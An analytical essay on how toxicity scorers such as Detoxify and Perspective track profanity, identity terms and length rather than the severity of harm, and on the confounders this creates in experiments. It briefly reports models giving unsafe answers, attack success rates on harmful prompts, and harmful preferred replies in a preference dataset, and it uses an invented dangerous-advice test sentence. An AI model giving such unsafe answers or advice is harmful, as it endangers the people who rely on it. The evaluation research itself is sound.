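In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) evaluated language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In an appendix, they report Perspective scores for the models' answers on subjects such as economic crime, violence and self-harm, and state that the score "quantifies the severity of harmful content". One model, DeepMath-Zero, gave unsafe answers at a high rate, but its average scores were fairly low, between 0.12 and 0.32 depending on the subject.

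DeepMath-Zero's frequent unsafe answers may be mild, as its Perspective scores would suggest if they measured severity, or they may be calmly worded but as dangerous as other models' unsafe answers. A developer would need to respond very differently in each case, but can't tell the two apart from Perspective's scores. A judge with a graded rubric could tell them apart by rating only the unsafe answers for the damage they might do.

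### A test with two Reddit forums

*Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (Snoswell et al., 2023) tested whether Detoxify's scores could be used to identify which of two models had been trained on the more misogynistic source. The sources were posts from two Reddit forums, r/Incels and r/ForeverAlone. r/Incels was for "involuntary celibates", men who blamed women for their lack of sexual relationships. Reddit banned it in 2017, and news reports had connected it with several mass murders. r/ForeverAlone is also about loneliness and difficulty with relationships, but earlier studies that examined both forums closely found it much less misogynistic. Women could take part, and its moderators did more to keep harmful members out.

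The researchers started with Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter language model. They trained one copy further on posts from r/Incels and another on posts from r/ForeverAlone. Each model then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each sentence opening in RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify's *multilingual* model scored the continuations, and the researchers summarised the scores with two metrics. The worst-case metric, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest score for each opening, averaged across all openings. The frequency metric is the share of all continuations that score above 0.5.

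They also used a lexicon of misogynistic language that specialists had compiled for studying such forums. It has nine word lists, for themes such as hostility, belittling and physical violence, and a continuation counts as misogynistic if it contains at least one word from any list. All the figures below are on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse:

| Model | Detoxify, worst case | Detoxify, frequency | Misogyny lexicon |
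|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B before further training | 49.35 | 6.65 | 5.72 |
| Trained on r/Incels | 35.05 | 12.03 | 9.40 |
| Trained on r/ForeverAlone | 76.71 | 9.08 | 5.50 |

(An appendix gives 32.05 instead of 35.05 for the r/Incels model, which doesn't affect the order.)

By the worst-case metric, training on r/Incels made Pythia less toxic, and the r/ForeverAlone model was more than twice as bad. The r/Incels model ranked last by both the frequency metric and the lexicon.

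The two Detoxify metrics can disagree because the worst-case metric counts only one continuation per opening. Suppose that two models each continue four openings 25 times. Model A writes 12 toxic continuations, all for the same opening. Model B writes only 9, but spreads them over all four. If toxic continuations score 0.9 and the others 0.1, the results are:

| | Toxic continuations | Frequency | Worst case |
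|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 of 100 | 12% | (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.30 |
| Model B | 9 of 100 | 9% | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.90 |

The published averages show that something like this happened with the Reddit models. For the r/Incels model, the highest score per opening averaged 0.3505, so at most 70% of openings can have had a continuation scoring above 0.5. The model averaged 3.01 such continuations per opening (12.03% of 25), so the openings that had any averaged at least 4.29 each.

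The same reasoning gives an upper limit for the r/ForeverAlone model. Openings without a high-scoring continuation add at most 0.5 each, so an average of 0.7671 means that at least 53% of openings had one. The model averaged 2.27 high-scoring continuations per opening, or at most 4.25 per affected opening. The r/Incels model's high-scoring text was therefore more concentrated, even under the assumptions that make the two models most alike. It may have mostly followed openings about women or dating, though nobody seems to have checked.

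Snoswell and colleagues' conclusion that Detoxify can't meaningfully distinguish the two models seems a little too strong, because the frequency metric separates them in the expected direction and by far more than its margin of error. More worryingly, a researcher who had reported only the worst-case metric, a standard choice, would have concluded that r/Incels was the better forum to learn from. Neither metric measures how bad the high-scoring continuations were.

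The lexicon doesn't measure severity either. The r/Incels model used more words than the r/ForeverAlone model from the lists for belittling (1.57% of continuations against 0.77%), hostility (2.08% against 1.51%) and stoicism (1.67% against 0.16%). But the original Pythia model used the most words for physical and sexual violence. Someone who considers violent language the most serious kind could conclude from the same counts that both forums had made the model milder.

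The study has other limits, and its title calls the results preliminary:

- The researchers had not yet analysed the generated text by reading it systematically. They relied on earlier work about the forums, and a model's output can differ from its training text.
- A lexicon counts words without considering what they mean in context, so a sentence that condemns misogyny can count as misogynistic.
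- After cleaning, there were 16,204 posts from r/Incels and 51,167 from r/ForeverAlone. Each model went through its posts five times, so the r/ForeverAlone model had about three times as much further training. Some of the difference between the models could come from that.
- The margins of error cover variation in the continuations. They don't show how much the results would change if the team trained the models again.

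The experiment is a good reason to distrust a single Detoxify summary, but weaker evidence about how well the underlying scores track misogyny.

### The severe-toxicity output

Detoxify also has an output for severe toxicity. In the Civil Comments data, the corresponding label is the share of raters who chose "Very Toxic", and it contains information that the main label lacks. For example, one comment in Hugging Face's *civil comments*, a copy of the dataset, complains that people may smear Christian sects but not Muslims. Its toxicity label is 0.9125 and its severe-toxicity label is 0.05. These figures would fit 80 raters, of whom 73 called the comment toxic and only 4 called it very toxic.

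In principle, researchers could rank comments by hostility more sensibly if they added the two labels together instead of using the toxicity label alone. If "Toxic" counts as 1, "Very Toxic" as 2 and any other answer as 0, the sum of the labels is the average grade that raters gave. The comment about Christian sects gets 0.96. A comment that 60% of raters called toxic, including 50% who called it very toxic, would get 1.10 and rank higher.

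Adding Detoxify's severe-toxicity score to its toxicity score would barely change the result, because the severe-toxicity scores are so small. In Snoswell and colleagues' experiment, the highest severe-toxicity score among 25 continuations averaged between 0.007 and 0.026, depending on which of the three models was tested. At most about one continuation in 10,000 scored above 0.5 for severe toxicity, compared with 7 to 12 in 100 for toxicity.

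People also rarely give severe ratings. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* had five people rate each comment on a five-step scale. The median rating was "Not at all toxic" for 53% of comments and "Extremely toxic" for only 1%. A random sample of such comments would contain few severe examples for training a model. Even these ratings mostly reflected intensity. A comment saying that women can't be responsible for hiring people was among those rated slightly or moderately toxic, although an employer who acted on it could deny many women jobs.

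Bonagiri and colleagues avoided Perspective's severe-toxicity score because most of its values are close to zero and a few extreme cases can dominate a comparison. According to *How toxic is antisemitism?*, several other studies used this score to select "particularly toxic" texts, taking those that scored at least 0.8. Applying that threshold to Detoxify's *multilingual* model would probably exclude almost all texts.

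On text from RealToxicityPrompts, Snoswell and colleagues found a correlation between Detoxify and Perspective scores of 0.86 for toxicity but only 0.42 for severe toxicity. A correlation can be low partly because nearly all the values are close together, so this doesn't prove that either scorer is wrong. But the two scorers could rank the most severe texts quite differently.

Small scores, such as 0.01 and 0.02, can still be useful for ranking. Someone with a collection of insults and threats could reasonably sort the top toxicity band by severe toxicity and have people check a sample. This would rank the texts by how hateful or aggressive they seem to raters. That is closer to severity than plain toxicity is, but it still leaves out fraud and dangerous advice.

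### Asking which of two comments is worse

Jigsaw's competition on severity had raters choose the worse of two comments. Jigsaw explains that people have different standards for calling a single comment toxic, and that a majority vote discards information about their disagreement. Comparing two comments is easier, and raters agree much more when one is clearly worse. If neither is toxic, they often choose at random. The competition used about 14,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages and several hundred thousand judgments by professional raters.

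Pairs can separate comments that a yes/no label treats as equal. A standard way to turn such choices into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each comment a severity value *v* and assumes that

$$P(\text{A judged worse than B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

If everyone calls both a jibe and a death threat toxic, both get a label of 1. But if 95 in 100 people pick the death threat as the worse of the two, its value must be about 2.9 higher than the jibe's. This calculation uses the same sigmoid as Detoxify, but the difference comes from judgments about which comment is worse rather than whether each one is toxic.

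The models that Das and colleagues built for this task, with their hand-weighted labels, agreed with the raters on about 80% of the test pairs. This may be closer to the maximum than it sounds, because raters sometimes ordered the same pair differently and no scorer can agree with both orderings. For example, if raters were unanimous on 60% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, a perfect scorer would reach only about 87%. The actual split may have been different, so it isn't clear how much the models could have improved.

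These results suggest that a model can learn to rank hostile comments by severity moderately well when people have defined the order and the training labels reflect degrees of toxicity. They don't show the same for a score trained only to separate toxic from non-toxic comments. The raters' task was also somewhat vague, since Jigsaw describes it in one place as marking the "more harmful" comment and in another as identifying the "more toxic" one. The difference may matter little when comparing two insults, but it would matter a lot when comparing an insult with a scam letter.

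The researcher with ten thousand harmful documents could borrow the method and change the question to "Which of these could do more damage if the intended reader acted on it or believed it?" Comparing 300 documents, each in 20 pairs, would take 3,000 judgments, or about 25 hours at 30 seconds each. Some pairs should combine different types of document, because comparing insults only with insults and recipes only with recipes would produce two scales that can't be compared with each other.

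## How topic and wording change the score

Two documents can be equally harmful and still get very different toxicity scores because one contains swearing, a mention of gay people or a quoted insult. A classifier learns which words and phrases tended to appear in comments that raters called toxic. Many of these are insults and threats, but others come from subjects that people often fight about or from the way a particular group talks.

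### How a neutral word raises the score

Jigsaw's own researchers documented the problem early. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. It gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that rate also holds for the training comments, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

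$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

A classifier that knew only that a comment contained this word would minimise its training penalty by scoring it at 0.58, six times the average. The same calculation gives about 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim", 12% for "white" and 6% for "heterosexual". (These are rough, because the published frequencies are rounded.)

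A network that reads the whole sentence can do better, but only if training penalises it for relying on the word "gay". That requires many harmless comments containing the word, and Wikipedia's talk pages had too few. Any feature that is more common in toxic comments can raise the score in the same way, which is also why modern classifiers score old newspapers inaccurately.

### Names of groups

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the imbalance by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 short sentences built from templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". For each identity term *t*, they compared the false-positive rate with the overall rate and added up the differences:

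$$\sum_{t} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|$$

The fix reduced the total difference between groups by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, so most of it remained. Adding the same number of random passages instead didn't reduce it (77.72). The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed with the fix, going from 0.960 to 0.959.

Perspective used the same method. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compared Perspective's first version with its sixth, using the AUCs that Jigsaw later built into its second Kaggle challenge. One of these AUCs is the chance that a toxic sentence about other groups outscores a harmless sentence about the group in question. For "homosexual" it rose from 0.43 to 0.91, which means the first version gave the harmless sentence the higher score more often than not. For "gay" it rose from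 0.57 to 0.84.

These AUCs only compare toxic sentences with harmless ones. Borkan and colleagues also compared toxic sentences with each other, which matters more to someone ranking harmful documents. In the sixth version, a toxic template sentence about gay people still scored higher than a toxic sentence about other groups about 85% of the time. Among harmless sentences, the one about gay people scored higher 97% of the time. An unbiased score would give about 50% in both cases, because the templates were the same for every group.

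On real comments, the sixth version was better mainly for those shorter than 100 characters. Results for comments of all lengths changed much less.

### How much the "unbiased" model helps

Unitary trained Detoxify's *unbiased* model to avoid this problem, so criticism based on Perspective's first version may not apply to it. There are still three reasons to doubt that the problem is solved.

The first limitation is that Unitary trained and evaluated the model on only nine identities, those with more than 500 examples in the test set. They include women, Muslims, and gay and lesbian people, but not transgender, Asian or Latino people. The comments were also unbalanced, much like Wikipedia's. Borkan and colleagues report that 28% of comments mentioning gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

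Second, the headline score of 93.74 blends the overall AUC with the three bias AUCs, which can hide a weak component. If the four parts had equal weight, and three of them were 0.97 while the one for harmless comments mentioning a group was only 0.84, the blend would be 0.9375, or 93.75 on Unitary's scale. The real components may be more even, but Unitary's guide gives only the total.

The third study, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), tested both English Detoxify models on about 7,800 passages that six language models had written about 34 identity groups. People had labelled 46% of the passages hateful. *Unbiased* caught 91.7% of the hateful passages with a precision of 0.727, and *original* caught 91.1% with a precision of 0.716. These figures imply that *unbiased* flagged about 30% of the passages that weren't hateful and *original* about 31%,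 though some of those passages may still have been rude. The bias training seems to have made little difference on this material.

Becker and colleagues also found that eight of their nine detectors, including both Detoxify models, wrongly flagged many texts about gay people. Perspective flagged 87 hateful texts correctly and 508 others by mistake. One harmless text read, "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." The team suspects that its choice of thresholds caused these errors, because the problem didn't appear in the original study's results. There were at most 486 generated passages per group, too few to produce these counts. The counts probably refer to human-written comments that the team also tested.

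Newer language models are less sensitive to group names, but the names still affect some of their verdicts. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) had four of these models classify hateful sentences that differed only in the group named. Swapping the name changed at least one verdict for 10.5% of sentence templates with Hy4, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. The clearest error was that Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate in the same sentences about other groups, the reverse of Perspective's early error.

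### Swearing, slurs and counterspeech

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote 3,728 short test sentences, many of them in contrasting pairs. "I hate immigrants", for example, goes with "I love immigrants". They tested Perspective in December 2020, using its "identity attack" score rather than its toxicity score and counting anything above 0.5 as hateful. In the examples below, X stands for a group:

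| Type of sentence | Example | Hateful? | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate X" | Yes | 98.6% |
| Implied contempt | "X belong in a zoo" | Yes | 85.0% |
| Swearing at nobody | "Sh*t, I forgot my keys" | No | 98.0% |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two X" | No | 84.1% |
| Praise | "X are great" | No | 54.0% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group | A greeting between friends | No | 28.4% |
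| Objection to hatred | "You have to stop calling X disgusting" | No | 18.4% |
| Hatred quoted and condemned | "Statements like 'X are scum' are deeply hurtful" | No | 15.6% |
| Hatred negated | "No X deserves to die" | No | 3.8% |

Perspective seems to have detected hateful phrases but given too little weight to the words that reversed their meaning. Anti-racist articles that quote racists could therefore score higher than politely worded racist essays. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies that also found that classifiers penalise counterspeech and reclaimed slurs.

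Perspective did well on swearing here, probably because the test used its identity-attack score. A toxicity score is more sensitive to rude words, as Detoxify's jump on the "stupid essay" sentence illustrates. Other moderation tools may have a similar weakness. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) examined AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's automatic moderator. On one dataset, nearly 73% of the harmless texts that AutoMod wrongly blocked contained profanity. The dataset was full of swearing, so this figure is only suggestive without knowing how many of the harmless texts that AutoMod let through also contained profanity.

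*DART* gives a more recent example of the problem with quotation. It trained a language model to acknowledge differences between groups when they are relevant to a question. Among the answers whose hate scores rose most, a hate-speech detector flagged 68.4%, up from 28.4% before training. Both rates are much higher than they would be for a random sample. Another model then rewrote these answers without the words that seemed to trigger the detector. The share flagged fell to 46.2%, while the share judged appropriate hardly changed (90.1% instead of 91.2%). The remaining answers were apparently flagged because an answer that refutes a claim about a group has to name the group and repeat the claim.

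These errors are avoidable. The four language models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of 0.953 to 0.966 on HateCheck. Perspective's balanced accuracy is only 0.69, because it classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so the newer models may have seen some of it in training, but they also scored above 0.91 on a second dataset.

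### Dialect

The same word can be an insult in one community and a greeting in another. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples of toxicity scores from Perspective. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, scored 95%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, while a friendly equivalent containing a reclaimed slur scored 90%. Each pair changes both the dialect and the rudeness of the words, so the examples don't show how much each affects the score.

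The main experiment used a classifier that the researchers had trained on about 25,000 tweets, rather than Perspective or Detoxify. It wrongly labeled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For a classifier trained on a different collection, the rates of wrongly labeling tweets as abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. Error rates like these would produce a large difference in measured "toxicity" between two groups of harmless tweets, one in each dialect.

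Much of the bias came from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect and to 30.1% when they asked workers to think about the author's likely race. A larger classifier trained on the original labels would probably reproduce the bias more closely. Jigsaw's raters also judged comments without knowing who had written them, so Detoxify is likely to have the same problem, though the effect could be much larger or smaller.

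### Hostility in ordinary words

Classifiers can also make the opposite mistake and give a low score to an attack that contains no rude words. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* reports average Perspective scores for the 5,000 most retweeted tweets mentioning the account of the actress Amber Heard, who had accused Johnny Depp of domestic violence. Explicitly misogynistic tweets averaged 0.572 and implicitly misogynistic ones 0.493, while the remaining tweets, which were supportive, neutral or promotional, averaged 0.193.

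Perspective's scores also depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| Kind of attack | Researchers' category | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on her as a woman | Explicit | 0.619 |
| Declaring her the real perpetrator | Implicit | 0.581 |
| Call for violence or punishment | Explicit | 0.504 |
| Claims that the evidence contradicts her | Implicit | 0.423 |
| Sarcasm | Implicit | 0.356 |

Calls for violence or punishment, arguably the most dangerous kind of tweet, scored lower on average than statements that Heard was guilty. A tweet could belong to several categories, so some of the implicit attacks also contained open insults that raised their categories' averages. A calm tweet sarcastically thanking Heard for proving that nobody takes male victims seriously scored 0.28, while a crude joke about excrement in Depp's bed scored 0.69.

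Better training data can help. *ToxiGen* (2022) is a large set of sentences about minority groups, written by the language model GPT-3. Most of the toxic ones contain no slurs or swearing. Further training on this set improved two existing classifiers, HateBERT and ToxDectRoBERTa, on three sets of human-written text. But the labels are rather unreliable, because *ToxiGen* counts every sentence generated from a toxic prompt as toxic.

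In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) had students relabel some of these sentences along with posts from several other datasets. The students also marked the words that made a text toxic. The median marked passage was a single word, which helps explain why classifiers that rely on vocabulary often work, but in a third of the toxic texts the students marked the whole sentence.

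Perspective did badly on the 982 test texts. Even with a threshold of 0.20, chosen to suit the data, its accuracy was 0.50, its precision 0.48 and its recall 0.77. About 47% of the texts were toxic, so these figures imply that Perspective flagged 77% of the toxic texts and about 75% of the others. Its F1 was 0.59, while flagging every text would have given 0.64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model released in 2025, had an accuracy of 0.77 without being given any examples, and a RoBERTa classifier trained on the dataset reached 0.79.

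Atil and colleagues found Perspective's result surprising and don't explain it. It is much worse than most other tests would suggest, so it probably reflects this mixture of texts more than Perspective's usual performance. They didn't test Detoxify. A new classifier trained on the dataset could also still learn to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of toxicity, since 75% of the texts about Black people are toxic but only 33% of those about Native Americans are.

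### Other languages

Detoxify's current *multilingual* model was trained on Jigsaw's English comments and translations of them. A translation can carry over an ordinary insult, but it is unlikely to contain slurs and coded phrases that exist only in Russian or Turkish. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which adapted HateCheck's tests to other languages, similarly had to drop the sentences with reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. It also covers languages such as German, Arabic and Mandarin that are not among the seven Unitary recommends for its model.

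A high AUC within each language doesn't make scores comparable between languages. Suppose that harmless Italian comments score 0.1 and toxic ones 0.4, while harmless Turkish comments score 0.5 and toxic ones 0.8. The AUC is 100 in both languages, but in a combined ranking every harmless Turkish comment ranks above every toxic Italian one. Ranking each language separately is safer, as the developers of Apertus did when they filtered their training data.

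### Long documents

Some of the difference between two documents' scores may come from their length and layout. Because of Detoxify's 512-token limit, much depends on how a researcher handles the excess. Take a document of ten sentences, of which one scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0.02:

| Method | Document's score |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.108 |
| Mean of the logits, converted back to a score | 0.036 |
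| First half only, if the bad sentence is in the second half | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, this document would count as toxic only if it were scored by its maximum. Scored by its mean, it would rank as less toxic than a document whose ten sentences all scored 0.15. Averaging the logits gives the one bad sentence even less weight, so the advice to sort by logits may not apply to averaging them.

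The mean also dilutes a bad sentence as the document grows. With 99 harmless sentences instead of nine, the mean would fall from 0.108 to 0.029, although a reader would still see the same threat. The maximum, by contrast, is more likely to be wrongly high in a longer document. If Detoxify wrongly gives a high score to one harmless sentence in a hundred, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% in a harmless document of ten sentences and about 63% in one of 100.

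The maximum score suits a search for documents that contain anything abusive, and the mean suits an estimate of how much of the text is abusive. For ranking documents by severity, the maximum is usually better, because a serious threat is no less serious when harmless text surrounds it. Splitting all documents into pieces of similar size and averaging each document's three highest scores would reduce the influence of a single mistake. A researcher could also rank the documents both ways and check how many change bands.

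Scoring each sentence separately can make a harmless remark look threatening, as with the researcher's faulty experiments, but it can also hide an attack. In the HateCheck template "Of course they are stupid. They are just X after all.", the second sentence is contemptuous only because of the first.

Bias may also be worse in short text. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments tended to be shorter and that their network was sensitive to length, so they balanced the passages they added by length as well as by identity term. In Perspective's first version, identity mentions distorted the scores of short comments more than those of comments in general. Scoring a document sentence by sentence could therefore increase the effect of a group's name on the score, though nobody seems to have measured this for Detoxify.

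### Testing a scorer with minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one respect, so any difference in their scores must come from that change. Researchers can use such pairs to test how sensitive a scorer is to wording and topic before relying on it to score a collection of texts.

Scoring sentences that mean the same thing but are worded differently, such as a threat with and without swearing, tests how wording affects the score. Changing only the topic word in a sentence tests how topic affects it. "I am writing a book about ___" is harmless whether the missing word is "gardening", "Islam" or "rape", so a large spread in scores would show that the topic alone changes the score.

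The two can be combined in sets of four:

| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | "You can leave your insulin at home this month." | "You can leave your bloody insulin at home this month, you idiot." |
| Harmless | "You can leave your umbrella at home this month." | "You can leave your bloody umbrella at home this month, you idiot." |

Let $z$ be the logit of each sentence, with D or H for dangerous or harmless and P or R for polite or rude. The average effects of wording and danger are

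$$\Delta_{\text{wording}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(z_{DR} - z_{DP}) + (z_{HR} - z_{HP})\right]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{danger}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(z_{DP} - z_{HP}) + (z_{DR} - z_{HR})\right]$$

In an invented example, a classifier scores dangerous sentences 0.01 when polite and 0.97 when rude, and harmless sentences 0.005 when polite and 0.98 when rude. On average, rudeness raises the score by 8.6 logits and danger raises it by 0.1. Sorting sentences by this score would sort them almost entirely by politeness.

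One set of four proves little, because the result could depend on a single odd word. If the effect typically varies by 2 logits between sets, 100 varied sets would give a standard error of 0.2 logits, small enough to detect any effect that matters. The sets should resemble the collection in style and subject. To test whether position affects the score in long documents, the researcher can insert the same sentence at the beginning, middle or end of a harmless text and compare the scores.

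Changing a sentence's wording can easily change its meaning, so people should check the pairs before scoring them. Röttger and colleagues had five annotators label every HateCheck sentence. They dropped the 22 sentences on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all others built from the same templates. They also warn that passing such a test only shows the absence of one weakness. Even if swearing doesn't change a classifier's scores on nine-word sentences, HateCheck's average length, it may still change the score of a two-page story.

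## What goes wrong when subsets are compared by toxicity score

Researchers might train or test one model on the highest-scoring tenth of a collection of harmful documents and another on the lowest-scoring tenth. If the results differ, the difference may not come from how harmful the documents are.

That conclusion can be wrong even if the experiment is large and carefully run. The groups may differ only slightly in harm, making a real effect of harm hard to detect. They may also differ widely in profanity, topic, length or source. Any such feature is a confounder if it varies with the score and could itself explain the result.

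### The closest published experiments

No published experiment seems to have done exactly this with Detoxify. The closest ones used Perspective to rank ordinary web pages, most of which were probably harmless.

In the same work that introduced RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues scored about eight million web pages. They took roughly 150,000 pages from the top 2% and as many from the bottom 2%, and gave GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, further training on one group or the other. The average score was 0.591 in the top group and 0.021 in the bottom group. The table shows how often at least one of 25 short outputs scored 0.5 or more:

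| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before further training | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Trained on the bottom 2% | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Trained on the top 2% | 93% | 77% | 96% |

The training text clearly affected how toxic the outputs were by Perspective's measure, which is all Gehman and colleagues claim. The comparison was also fair in that the two groups had almost the same number of pages, and the two models predicted ordinary web text about equally well after further training. The high scores therefore don't come from a model that further training had broken.

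This does not show that more *harmful* text produced a more harmful model. Unreliable news sites had a larger share of toxic pages than reliable ones, and pages shared on banned or restricted Reddit forums also tended to score higher. If the top-group model had repeated more false claims, the unreliable news in its training text might have been the cause. Three of the researchers checked Perspective's scores by hand on 100 pages and agreed with them 88% of the time, but they too were judging toxicity rather than harm.

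Researchers also split collections by score to test existing models. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) divides the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts into "harmless" ones that score below 0.3 and toxic ones that score above 0.7. Leaving out the middle makes the groups more distinct in score, but a method that can tell them apart may only be detecting swear words.

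### An example with known answers

Real collections rarely include a reliable measure of harm, so the problem is easier to see with invented data. Suppose each of ten thousand documents has a toxicity score, a level of harm and a level of profanity. The three are jointly normal (they follow bell curves and are linearly related), each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score has a correlation of 0.3 with harm and 0.7 with profanity.

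The top tenth of documents by score averages 1.755 and the bottom tenth averages −1.755, a gap of 3.51 standard deviations. The gap in each of the other variables is this number multiplied by its correlation with the score:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = 0.3 \times 3.51 \approx 1.05 \qquad \Delta_{\text{profanity}} = 0.7 \times 3.51 \approx 2.46$$

The researcher now gives each document to a language model and measures something about the reply, such as how hostile it is. The gap between the two groups depends on what affects the reply:

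| What affects the reply | Effect per standard deviation | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Profanity only | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.2 each | 0.70 |

If only harm matters, the experiment may well miss its effect. With 100 documents per group, the standard error is about 0.14, and a gap of 0.21 would fail to reach the usual 5% significance level about two times in three. The researcher would need around 350 documents per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Sorting by harm itself would widen the gap to 0.70, and about 32 documents per group would be enough. Sorting by a score that correlates only 0.3 with harm therefore requires about 11 times as many documents. A null result might mean that harm has no effect, or just that the groups were too similar in harm.

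If only the documents' profanity makes replies more hostile, the experiment will probably find a large and highly significant gap, and the researcher would wrongly attribute it to the documents' harmfulness. Even if profanity and harmfulness have equal effects, 70% of the gap comes from profanity.

The two effects can also cancel out. If one standard deviation of harm raised hostility by 0.2 and one standard deviation of profanity lowered it by 0.086, the gap would be almost exactly zero.

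The names "severe" and "mild" also fit the groups in this example poorly. Only about 22% of the top group would be in the most harmful tenth of the collection, compared with 10% of a random group. About 3% of the bottom group, or around 30 of the "mild" thousand, would also be in that tenth.

Nobody knows how strongly toxicity scores correlate with harm in a typical collection of harmful documents. The correlations could be higher than these for insults and threats, but in a mixed collection they could be negative, because scam letters and instructions for making poisons tend to be polite. At a correlation of −0.2, the "severe" group would be 0.70 standard deviations less harmful than the "mild" one.

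### Groups that differ in source and topic

Some researchers choose their groups by source instead of by score, for example by treating text from a notorious forum as toxic and a filtered web collection as clean. This can give a much stronger contrast in toxicity, but the groups also differ in many other ways.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with about a billion parameters on C4, a large collection of filtered web text, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They then tried to make each model less toxic. One of their methods was steering, which finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and suppresses them as the model generates text.

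On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the model trained only on C4 had a toxicity score of 31 out of 100, and a model whose training data was 10% 4chan scored 46. After weak steering, the order reversed, with the C4 model at 25 and the 4chan model at 20. Li and colleagues argue that a model needs to train on toxic text to form a clear internal representation of toxicity, and that developers can then suppress toxicity more easily.

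This may be right, and other evidence in the study supports it. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal activity to recognise toxic text were more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan than for the one with none. Keeping C4 constant also rules out the possibility that the models got worse at something because they had less clean text. But 4chan differs from C4 in several ways besides toxicity:

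- It consists of forum posts, and C4 consists mostly of web pages, so the models also saw more informal writing and more arguments.
- It covers different subjects.
- It came on top of C4, so the total amount of training text rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

Adding the same amount of text from a friendlier forum would have helped separate these explanations. If that also made the models easier to steer, toxicity would be a less likely cause.

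The outcome measure is also mostly toxicity, since Li and colleagues graded the outputs with Perspective. Their closest test of broader harm was to attack the models with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the C4 model and 38.5% for the model with 10% 4chan. That difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that toxic training text makes models safer.

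The Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022 and developers have used to train more than 200 models, has similar problems. Crowd workers either asked an AI model for help or tried to provoke a harmful reply, and then compared two replies. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) found that the "helpful" part is largely about subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while the "harmless" part is about subjects such as digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The helpful part also has longer conversations, and the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part. If someone trained one model on each part, a difference between the models could come from the subjects, the conversation lengths or the frequency of these words as easily as from harm.

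Comparing the replies people preferred with those they rejected would avoid most differences in topic, but it might not give much contrast in harm. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled 4,200 of the preferred replies in the harmless part by hand. Only 11.8% were what the dataset's creators had presumably wanted, such as a refusal with an explanation. Another 43.7% were harmful themselves and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. The other 44.5% were useless, for example because the model had misunderstood the question. The dataset also has no labels for severity, even though its provocative prompts range from one about alphabet soup to others about violent crimes.

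Two subsets of a dataset can have similar toxicity scores. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) used Perspective to score the replies in a preference dataset, and the averages were 0.13 for preferred replies and 0.18 for rejected ones. More than nine in ten replies in each group scored 0.5 or less. Two models, each trained on one of these groups, could easily turn out similar even if toxic training text has a strong effect.

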